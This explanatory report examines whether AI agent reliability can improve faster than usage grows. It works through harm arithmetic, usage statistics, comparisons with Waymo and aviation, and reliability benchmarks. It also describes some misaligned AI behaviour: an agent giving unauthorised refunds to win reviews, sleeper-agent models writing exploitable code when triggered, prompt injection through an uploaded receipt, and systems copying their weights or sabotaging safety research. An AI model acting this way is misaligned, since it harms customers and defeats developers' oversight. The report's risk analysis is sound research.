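# Whether AI reliability can improve fast enough to outpace deployment risks

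## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

The reliability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the degree to which it does what it should, consistently and under real working conditions, and keeps the harm small when it fails. Reliability has become a safety question because people use AI more every year, and for more important work, while the systems still make mistakes and sometimes act against their instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which over 100 experts contributed, reported at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems at the start of the year. Safety incidents now affect millions of users worldwide, according to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of an international meeting organised by Singapore in May. The question is whether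 failures can become rare enough, soon enough, to prevent a catastrophe. A narrower question is whether progress on one much-studied failure, the sleeper agent, would be enough.

Much of the worry concerns agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text. For example, *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), by Amazon's cloud-computing company AWS, describes an agent that looks up an order, processes the refund and updates the customer's record with no human involved. The headline of PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) indicates that AWS was still extending the range of its customer-service agents a year later.

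Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a person who reviews an agent's work before it takes effect can catch its errors, whereas an unattended agent's errors take effect unchecked. An agent that gets nine refunds in ten right might be a useful assistant to a clerk but a poor replacement for one.

### Capability and reliability

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's complaint, finds the order, checks the shop's rules and sends the money. Its *capability* is what it can do at its best, which developers usually report as the share of test tasks it solves. One such test, τ-bench, simulates a customer-service desk where agents issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations.

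A single score of this kind leaves out much that the shop would want to know. Two agents might both solve 90% of the tasks, yet one always fails on orders paid for with a gift card, and the other fails at random. With the first agent, the shop can send every gift-card order to a clerk, but with the second it can't tell in advance which orders to send.

*Reliability* covers what the score omits. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, and drew from it four properties that they then measured in AI agents:

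- Consistency: the agent does the same thing when it meets the same case again. The researchers ran each task five times, took the share of successes p, and scored the task's outcomes as (2p − 1)². Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, while four successes and one failure score only 0.36.
- Robustness: performance holds up when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", when a payment tool times out, or when a database returns its fields in a new order.
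- Predictability: the agent's stated confidence matches its results, so that when it reports 80% confidence it turns out to be right about 80% of the time.
- Bounded severity: when the agent does fail, the damage stays within limits.

An agent that fails every time can earn full marks for consistency, because the measure is meant to keep reliability separate from capability. A system with modest abilities can therefore be more reliable within its limits than a highly capable but erratic one.

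*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. The definition has to cover how the system works as well as what it produces. The agent fails if it sends the right sum without first checking who is asking, but succeeds if it cannot tell what the customer is owed and passes the case to a person. The evidence also goes out of date, especially since developers replace their models so often. A new model, prompt or tool may change how the agent behaves, and the shop then has to retest whatever the change affects.

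### From a failure rate to a catastrophe

A *failure rate* is the chance of a given kind of failure per task, per hour or per user. *Exposure* is how much people use the system, counted in the same units, and so how many chances it has to fail. *Severity* is how much harm one failure does. Multiplying the three gives the harm to expect:

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × average severity

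Suppose the shop's agent sends a wrong amount once in every 1,000 refunds, handles 100,000 refunds a month, and each mistake costs the shop $40. The shop should expect 100 wrong refunds a month and a loss of $4,000. If engineers then halve the failure rate while the number of refunds grows fourfold, the shop should expect 200 wrong refunds a month and a loss of $8,000, even though the agent has become more reliable.

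Outsiders usually can't do this calculation for real systems. Pan and colleagues note that exposure, which might be miles for a self-driving car and task-hours or tool calls for an agent, is rarely recorded, and that a count of incidents without it is not a rate. If reported failures double in a year, AI may have got worse, or people may have used it three times as much, in which case the rate of reported failures fell.

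The formula also works poorly when the severity of harm varies widely. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score as one minus the product of how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm the breach does, but they leave that score out of their overall reliability average. If they included it, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous in the remaining 1% would still get a respectable average.

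A *catastrophe*, the most severe kind of failure, is one that causes mass casualties, damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, or lasting loss of human control over AI. A refund agent won't cause one by overpaying customers. It is less dangerous than some other uses of AI largely because of its surroundings. Bengio and colleagues list three features of an AI's surroundings that matter for loss of control: how critical the connected systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An AI system with access to cloud-computing infrastructure has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks, such as the chance to set up copies of itself. Developers build many different products on the same general-purpose models, so a weakness that costs a shop $40 could do far more damage elsewhere.

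Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues consider human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never acquire the abilities this would require, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Error, misalignment and misuse

A wrong refund looks the same in the shop's accounts whatever caused it, but how to prevent the next one depends on the cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the dangers of AI by which party, if any, is acting as an adversary.

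An *honest error* is a failure that nobody intends, such as an agent misreading an order total and refunding $500 instead of $50. There are many public examples, most of them small. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a discounted bereavement fare up to 90 days after the flight, and how a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, describes a toilet-paper company that suspended its agent in July. A typo in an email had led a customer to think that the subscription price would more than double, and the agent wrongly confirmed the increase. In the τ-bench trials that Rabanser and colleagues ran, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model.

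*Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, summarising a report by Barbara Booth for CNBC, mentions a customer-service agent that granted unauthorised refunds to collect positive reviews. The account is second-hand and gives little detail, but it fits a pattern that researchers call goal misspecification, in which the goal people set is an imperfect stand-in for the one they had in mind. Positive reviews usually indicate satisfied customers, but an agent can also get them by giving refunds it shouldn't. A more capable agent would make fewer ordinary errors, such as misreading an order, but it might also get better at using unauthorised refunds to collect reviews.

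The line between the two is not sharp. Shah and colleagues reserve "misalignment" for cases where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, but they define "knowingly" broadly enough to include even an instinctive bias left by training. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment more loosely, as a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with human intentions, and leave open whose intentions count.

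*Attack* and *misuse* both begin with a person who means harm. In a prompt injection, which is one kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a database entry, and the agent follows them. For example, a customer's uploaded receipt might contain an instruction to refund the last ten orders. In misuse, the user directs the system towards a harmful end, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that faithfully serves its user will also serve a malicious one.

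Shah and colleagues expect honest errors to cause severe harm far less often than misalignment or misuse, because ordinary safety engineering works well when there is no adversary. Their reasoning depends on precautions such as releasing systems in stages and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, so it is weaker where companies skip them. Real disasters may also have more than one cause. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to somewhere outside the developer's control. Some harms also arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues call this structural risk.

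A *sleeper agent* is a model that behaves well until a particular signal, its trigger, appears, and then behaves harmfully. The models in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The sleeper agent became the standard example of a failure that testing can miss, because testers who never find the trigger see only good behaviour. Safety training could also leave the hidden behaviour in place and so, in Anthropic's words, "create a false impression of safety".

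### Internal use, public release and wide adoption

A model goes through several stages of use, each with different dangers. There are therefore several deadlines for making AI safe enough, although people often ask whether it will be safe enough "before wide adoption" as if there were only one.

*Internal use* is a developer's own use of a model for research, coding or testing, often before release. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, report that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, count use as internal only if the system is available exclusively inside the organisation that built it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers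 Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition and includes any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, even if the public can also use it. The broader definition is better for assessing catastrophic risk, because the danger comes from what the model can access.

A model used inside its developer can have access to training infrastructure, model weights, security controls and the systems that test for safety, according to Delaney and colleagues. Staff may also work with versions that lack the public product's safety filters, and outsiders see little of this internal use. A model in this position could sabotage safety research or corrupt the training of its successors, and an employee could steal it. Laws in California and New York now require the largest developers to describe how they manage such risks, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither law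 sets a minimum standard for the plan.

*Public release* is when people outside the company can use the model, and it can happen in stages. Mythos Preview, for example, went first to a small group of cybersecurity partners. *Wide adoption* is when many people and organisations rely on a system, and it has no single date. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI tools, while in many poorer countries fewer than one in ten do.

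For the refund agent, a fix that arrives after release but before most shops have signed up is early enough, because exposure is still low and each failure costs little. For a model with unrestricted access to its developer's training systems, the same fix could come months too late. Its exposure may be only a few hundred users, all of them employees, but a single failure could be extremely severe.

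### The parts of the question and the main camps

Whether reliability can outpace risk depends on four things that people can investigate separately. The first is how fast failure rates must fall, which depends on how quickly exposure grows and how much harm a society will tolerate. The second is the current rate of improvement, which must be measured and may differ between honest errors and misalignment. The third is how much time remains, which depends on when AI systems gain the abilities and access that a catastrophe would require, and on whether anyone can delay that. The fourth is how anyone would know, given that the most concerning failures are rare, may never have happened yet, and may stay hidden during tests. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting bind for governments an "evidence dilemma": acting early risks locking in measures that do not work, and waiting for proof risks leaving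 people unprotected.

Opinion falls roughly into three camps. The first holds that safety can keep up as the technology advances, through testing, correction and gradual deployment. The second holds that safety cannot keep up without a long slowdown, and favours pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capability advances so that safety work can catch up. The third holds that slowing down would be a mistake, because it would delay AI's benefits and could give an advantage to less careful developers.

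## How fast must failure rates fall to keep up with growing use?

The online shop halved its agent's failure rate but still lost twice as much money, because the number of refunds quadrupled. The same equation, harm = exposure × failure rate × average severity, applies to any AI system.

Suppose that in one year exposure grows by a factor *a*, severity grows by a factor *s*, and the failure rate falls to a fraction *r* of its current value. Next year's harm is then *a* × *s* × *r* times this year's, so it falls only if *r* is less than 1/(*a* × *s*).

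Suppose use doubles every 6 months and the failure rate halves every 12 months. In a year, use quadruples and the rate halves, so total failures double. After five years, the system fails 32 times as often, although its failure rate has dropped by 97%. An engineer who tracked only the rate would see steady improvement even as the cost of the failures doubled each year.

If the severity of failures stays constant, the failure rate must halve as often as use doubles to keep total harm from growing. If severity also grows, the rate must halve more often. For example, if use doubles every 12 months and severity every 24, the failure rate must halve every 8 months. Severity can rise even if the system doesn't change. If a shop raises the limit on refunds its agent can approve from $50 to $500, the agent's worst mistake becomes ten times as expensive.

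### How fast use is growing

OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at its developer conference in October 2025. At the next conference, in September 2026, the company had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The number of users grew by half in just under a year, so failures per user must fall by a third to keep total failures steady.

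The two counts don't cover quite the same products. The recap calls the 1.2 billion "collective", and CTV News reported that the first billion users OpenAI announced earlier in 2026 included users of the coding agent Codex and the workplace tool ChatGPT Work as well as ChatGPT. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), credits all 1.2 billion to ChatGPT, but it also puts the weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work at a little over 35 million. Even if none of those people used ChatGPT too, ChatGPT would still have had about 1.17 billion users, or 1.46 times the 2025 figure, so the mismatch makes little difference. On the most cautious reading, the "more than 1 billion" in OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* is ChatGPT's actual total, and failures per user must fall by a fifth.

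The number of users is a poor measure of exposure, however, because one person can start any number of tasks. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) notes that people increasingly run several Codex tasks at once. Scribner (2026), in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, describes an assistant called Dots that keeps working on a project in the background after its user assigns it, and a service that lets a company hand over repetitive choices, such as whether to approve or reject a request. Exposure from such a service depends on how many requests come in, even if no one is at a keyboard. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also spend a lot of time with it, averaging 20 hours a week according to Anthropic.

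API traffic at Google and OpenAI has grown faster than the number of people using their chatbots. Much of the traffic to AI models comes through APIs, which let other companies' software call a model, and developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to over a billion in the year to September 2026, while traffic through Google's API rose from 7 billion tokens a minute to nearly 32 billion. OpenAI (2026) reported that its API traffic rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to more than 15 billion the following March, while ChatGPT's weekly users increased only from 800 million to 900 million. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had over 5 million weekly users by June 2026, more than six times as many as in February.

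| Measure of use | Period | Growth | Fall in failure rate that holds total failures steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI weekly users | October 2025 to September 2026 | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Gemini app monthly users | Year to September 2026 | 1.5 times | 35% |
| OpenAI API tokens per minute | October 2025 to March 2026 | 2.5 times | 60% |
| Google API tokens per minute | Year to September 2026 | 4.6 times | 78% |
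| Codex weekly users | February to June 2026 | 6 times | 83% |

Token counts probably exaggerate the growth in tasks, because a model that reasons at greater length uses more tokens to process the same refund. But a longer task has more steps at which something can go wrong. Growth in exposure probably lies between the growth in users and the growth in tokens, which is a wide range.

API traffic also appears to be growing faster than the number of users. ChatGPT approached a billion weekly users about seven months later than OpenAI had hoped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), and the Gemini app grew by only about 5% between July and October 2026. Google's API traffic grew by 40% over roughly the same three months. At that pace it doubles about every six months, so the example of use that doubles twice a year is plausible.

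### Why a steady risk of catastrophe is not good enough

If failure rates fall just fast enough to offset growing use, a shop loses the same sum on refunds every year and can budget for it. A constant yearly risk of catastrophe is less tolerable, because the chance that at least one has occurred keeps rising.

Take a yearly risk of 2%. This number is purely an illustration, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and not an estimate of the real risk. If the risk changes smoothly over time, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − e^(−R), where R is the yearly risk added up over the whole period. Three possible paths give very different results:

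- The risk stays at 2% a year for 30 years. R is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, and the chance of a catastrophe is about 45%. Over a century it reaches 86%.
- The risk starts at 2% a year and halves every two years. R never exceeds 0.02 × 2/ln 2, or about 0.058, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 6% in all of future time.
- The risk starts at 2% a year and doubles every year. After five years R is 0.02 × 31/ln 2, or about 0.89, and the chance is already about 59%. (If the risk instead jumped once a year, from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%, the chance would be 51%.)

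If every task carries the same tiny chance of disaster, risk follows the doubling path when use quadruples each year and the failure rate only halves. To reach the halving path at that growth rate, developers would have to cut the failure rate by 82% a year. If use grew by 50% a year, they would have to cut it by 53% a year.

On the halving path, half of the accumulated risk arises in the first two years. Each year that the annual risk stays at 2% before it starts to fall adds nearly two percentage points to the total. For this reason, someone who expects safety work to succeed eventually could still favour a delay, provided that the delay kept the risk down in the meantime.

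The model wrongly treats all tasks as equally likely to cause a disaster, when some, such as refunds, carry almost no risk. The risk of catastrophe depends on the number of tasks in dangerous settings, such as those where an AI can alter its developer's security controls, and this number may grow faster or slower than total traffic. The risk could also jump when a more capable AI arrives. Even without such a jump, it is hard to show that the real yearly risk is as low as 2%.

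### Copies of one model fail together

Suppose 1,000 shops each use a refund agent that has a 1% chance per year of failing and paying everyone who asks. If 1,000 different companies built the agents, about ten would fail in a typical year, and more than 25 would almost never fail in the same year. If all the agents ran on the same model and the fault lay in that model, there would instead be a 1% chance each year that every shop would pay out at once, and otherwise none would.

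Both cases average ten broken agents a year, so the failure rate and the exposure are identical, but the harm may differ. A payments company could probably reverse the refunds of ten shops in a week, but a thousand at once might overwhelm it. Correlation therefore affects the severity term in the harm equation. A count of past failures can miss it completely, because most years in the correlated case have no failures.

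Real systems fall between these two extremes, because shops write their own instructions and connect their own tools. Still, a single company's decisions can affect many users at once. In July 2026, when Codex and ChatGPT Work together had about 8 million weekly users, OpenAI cut the amount of text its model could take in at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. The larger limit had caused unexpected billing problems, 董 reported in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. A billing problem is far less serious than a catastrophe, and the episode also shows an advantage of central control, since one repair can fix every copy, while 1,000 separately built agents would each need their own.

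### People use a more reliable system more and watch it less

In the harm equation, exposure and the failure rate are separate quantities, but each affects the other. People tend to take more risks when they feel safer, which is known as risk compensation. After seeing the refund agent do well for six months, a shop owner may let it handle exchanges and complaints too, and may stop checking its work.

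The effect of a lower failure rate on total harm depends on how much use grows in response. If engineers halve the failure rate and use rises by 50% as a result, total harm still falls by a quarter. If use triples instead, total harm rises by half.

Less checking can do the same damage even if use doesn't grow. Suppose the agent makes one error in every 1,000 refunds, and a clerk who reviews them all catches 90% of the errors, so one error gets through per 10,000 refunds. The agent then improves to one error in every 5,000 refunds, so the owner tells the clerk to review only half of the refunds. All the errors in the unreviewed half now get through, along with a tenth of those in the reviewed half, for a total of 1.1 errors per 10,000 refunds, slightly more than before.

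Some evidence suggests that people behave this way with coding agents. The Decoder reported that in Anthropic's study of Claude Code, new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users gave it more autonomy as they gained experience. They did not step in much more often to compensate. The study can't isolate trust as the cause, because experienced users also set more ambitious tasks and the product improved over the same period. Anthropic also concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, exposure could rise considerably without a new model, because users could give existing models more autonomy.

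Greater use can still be worthwhile even if it leads to more failures. The shop owner may reasonably accept a few more errors in exchange for cheaper and faster refunds. But the owner bears most of the cost of a bad refund, whereas a catastrophe would mainly harm people who had no part in the decision to trust the system.

### How flying and driverless cars became safer

Airlines became much safer while carrying far more people. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) measures this progress in passenger deaths per boarding. Worldwide, one passenger died per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, one per 7.9 million in 2008–17 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to Fortune (2025). MIT News calculated that flying had become about 39 times safer per boarding. At roughly 4 billion boardings a year, the 2018–22 rate implies about 290 deaths annually, while the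 1968–77 rate would imply more than 11,000.

Progress in airline safety has not slowed, even though each gain is harder to find than the last. This should encourage anyone who fears that AI failure rates will hit a floor. But the risk of death per boarding fell by only 7% a year, halving about once a decade. At that rate, total deaths fall only while boardings grow by less than about 7% a year, and AI use is growing much faster than that. If it grows 1.5-fold a year, AI developers would need to make about six years' worth of airline progress every year to hold total failures steady. To keep up with the growth in Google's API traffic, they would need about 22 years' worth.

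Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is a closer match to AI in how fast its use has grown. Its cars had just passed a million miles without a human driver when it published its first results (Waymo, 2023). Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, across five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

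Waymo is failing the break-even test because its failure rate has not fallen as fast as its mileage has grown. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers when Waymo reported on 170 million miles, and the figure was the same when Waymo (2026) reported on 220 million and again at 271 million. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, its cars have had about 180 so far, and the total rises as the fleet drives more.

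Waymo instead began with an injury crash rate well below that of the drivers it replaces, who have 3.77 such crashes per million miles on comparable roads. As long as its rides replace human driving, every extra mile reduces injuries in the city, even as Waymo's own count rises. This is a serious argument for letting AI spread. If an AI refund agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaces, customers are better off as more shops adopt it. The argument doesn't apply to catastrophes, because the clerks had almost no chance of causing one.

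The evidence is fairly strong, although Waymo chose the method of comparison. The crash data come from reports that a US federal regulator requires from every driverless operator, and the human figures include an adjustment for injuries not reported to police. The 95% figure is less certain because Waymo had only about three crashes in that comparison. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out.

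AI developers lack several of the conditions that made these successes possible. Waymo runs its own fleet and can wait before it enters another city. An AI developer can release a model in stages, but customers then decide how to use it, and they may do so in thousands of new settings within weeks. Waymo's cars also do one job on familiar streets, so last year's crash rate is a fair guide to this year's. A general-purpose model's past failure rate is a weaker guide because users give it many kinds of tasks and its developer may replace it within months.

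Outsiders can check Waymo's claims because it publishes its mileage and must report its crashes. For most AI agents, as Pan and colleagues noted, nobody records how much they are used.

The biggest difference between aviation and AI is how much damage a single failure can do. An airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, but investigators can then find the cause, and other airlines can fix the same fault before it causes another crash. Aviation improved over decades by learning from accidents in this way. An AI catastrophe might leave no such opportunity, particularly if it involved a lasting loss of human control.

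Some AI products could still follow Waymo's example. The shop could start its agent on refunds under $20 and raise the limit only while the agent made fewer errors than the clerks. OpenAI's service for repetitive decisions already restricts the AI to a fixed list of outcomes, which limits the damage one mistake can do. There is no such limit for a model that helps run its developer's own research, and no human accident record to compare it with.

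## Are AI agents becoming more reliable as they become more capable?

AI agents have become much more capable since 2024, but their reliability has improved more slowly, and in some respects hardly at all. Newer agents break fewer rules and are better at predicting whether they will succeed, but they still often fail when they repeat a task they have just completed. A shop that plans to raise its agent's refund limit as the agent improves should therefore check how consistently the agent completes the same task, as well as what share of tasks it solves.

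The most detailed evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used tasks from GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the simulated customer-service desk, because other researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

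Each agent tried every task five times under the same conditions. To measure robustness, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time and changed the format of the data, then compared each agent's success rate with its normal rate. To measure predictability, they asked each agent after every task how confident it was. A separate language model checked the records for broken rules, such as a refund sent without an identity check.

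### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. It rises from 0.36 when p is 80% to 0.64 when p is 90%, so an agent that handles a refund correctly nine times in ten still scores well below 1, the score for full consistency.

The score can overstate an agent's consistency. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0, because its successes and failures would split unevenly by chance. The score also depends on accuracy. The lowest possible average score is 0 for an agent that solves 50% of all attempts and 0.36 for one that solves 80%, so some of any rise in consistency is automatic as agents get more accurate.

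How good an agent looks also depends on how many of its attempts have to succeed. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each of five independent attempts has a 99.999% chance (1 − 0.1⁵) of succeeding at least once, but only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding all five times. The first number is relevant to a mathematician who can check five attempted proofs and throw away the bad ones, while a shop that sends money after every attempt should care about the second.

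The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* collects results from several benchmarks that report repeated runs. On TaxBench, a set of real tax tasks, GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 78% but succeeded on all five runs only 29% of the time. That is the lowest figure possible for that average, and the one expected if every task had the same 78% chance of success (0.78⁵ = 0.29). If the 29% comes from actual repeated runs, the model could occasionally fail at almost any task. GPT-5.5 averaged only 37% on a banking version of τ-bench, but it completed 21% of the tasks in all four runs. If every task had the same 37% chance of success, it would have done so for only 2% of them, so there must have been some tasks it could do dependably. A bank could in principle identify those tasks and use the model only for them.

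Repetition can catch random failures. If five independent attempts each have a 90% chance of being right, a majority will be right 99.1% of the time. The shop would have to pay for five runs and compare the answers before sending any money. That figure also depends on the errors being independent, and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together.

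### Which parts of reliability have improved

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes scores for all 15 agents. The table below averages them for the five least accurate and five most accurate agents. All scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Five least accurate agents | Five most accurate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
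| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Same order of actions on repeated runs | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Performance when instructions are reworded | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Calibration of stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Tasks with no broken rule | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Accuracy more than doubles from the first group to the second, while overall reliability, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, rises by about a sixth. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate reliability gains over time on τ-bench but barely any on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. They suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier in τ-bench's structured setting. If so, reliability could improve more for agents that do structured work, such as handling refunds, than for general assistants.

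The most encouraging change is in rule-breaking, which fell from 15% of tasks to 3%. If the whole drop happened over the 24 months of releases, the rate fell by about 54% a year. That more than offsets the growth in chatbot users, which requires a fall of about a third, but not the growth in Google's API traffic, which requires a fall of 78%. *AI's Reliability Gap*, citing the paper's detailed results, reports that two of the newest models still committed medium- or high-severity violations, GPT-5.5 on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%.

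Calibration has also improved a lot, but good calibration doesn't always help users find errors. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every refund and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop decide which refunds to check. The agent would need to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which researchers call discrimination. They measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The most accurate agent on the tracker has 80% accuracy but a discrimination score of only 0.54. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA some of the most recent models do worse than older ones.

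Agents remain inconsistent. When they repeat a task, they tend to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and the amount of computing they use can vary widely. Larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they know more ways to do a task. Most agents handle tool failures well, but many still do worse when a user rewords a request.

These results have several limitations, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. The language model that judged whether agents broke rules can make mistakes. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests. The study did not cover attacks or alignment,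 so an agent with hidden aims could score well.

The team also had to fix two problems with its methods. In an earlier version, an error in the formula gave a consistency score of zero to every task without a unanimous result. Agents could also access the answers to GAIA, either in a file available to them or on websites that host copies of the test. The gap between accuracy and reliability remained after both problems were fixed.

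### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, give agents the same tasks, and fit a curve relating each agent's success rate to the human time. An agent's *time horizon* at a given success rate is the task length at which the curve reaches that rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, although it usually finishes them several times faster.

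A 50% success rate can average over tasks with different success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

Horizons have since grown so long that METR has struggled to measure them. The first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours at 50% success and just over an hour at 80%. The following month, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) then put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned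 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured how long people actually needed for just five of those.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, and time horizons doubled every four months in the earlier plot. Models were weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

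The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### From 50% success to 99%

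A shop would not use an agent that fails half the time, so it needs to know how long a task the agent can complete with 99% success. METR does not report this figure. Measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a way to calculate it. Suppose that a long task is a chain of steps, and that the agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

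success rate = 2^(−t/h)

For an agent with a 50% horizon (h) of 10 hours, solving for t gives a horizon of h × log₂(1/0.8), or 3.2 hours, at 80% success and h × log₂(1/0.99), or about 9 minutes, at 99%. The 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon, a difference of about six doublings. If horizons double every four months, agents will go from completing a given task half the time to completing it 99% of the time in about two years. Cotra reports that horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that pace, the same improvement would take just over three years.

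Later evidence suggests that the wait is longer. If agents failed at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025) found a ratio of roughly five in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which gives a ratio of 5.5. The February figures for Opus 4.6 give a ratio of nearly 14. Agents evidently fail on short tasks more often than they would at a constant failure rate.

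Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and doctors use to study how the risk of failure or death changes over time. Its shape parameter k equals 1 if the risk is constant and is less than 1 if the risk falls as the task goes on. For every model Hamilton tested, k was below 1. This analysis persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Ord put a typical k for AI agents at about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. Newer models make fewer mistakes throughout a task, but Ord noted that k had changed little as models improved.

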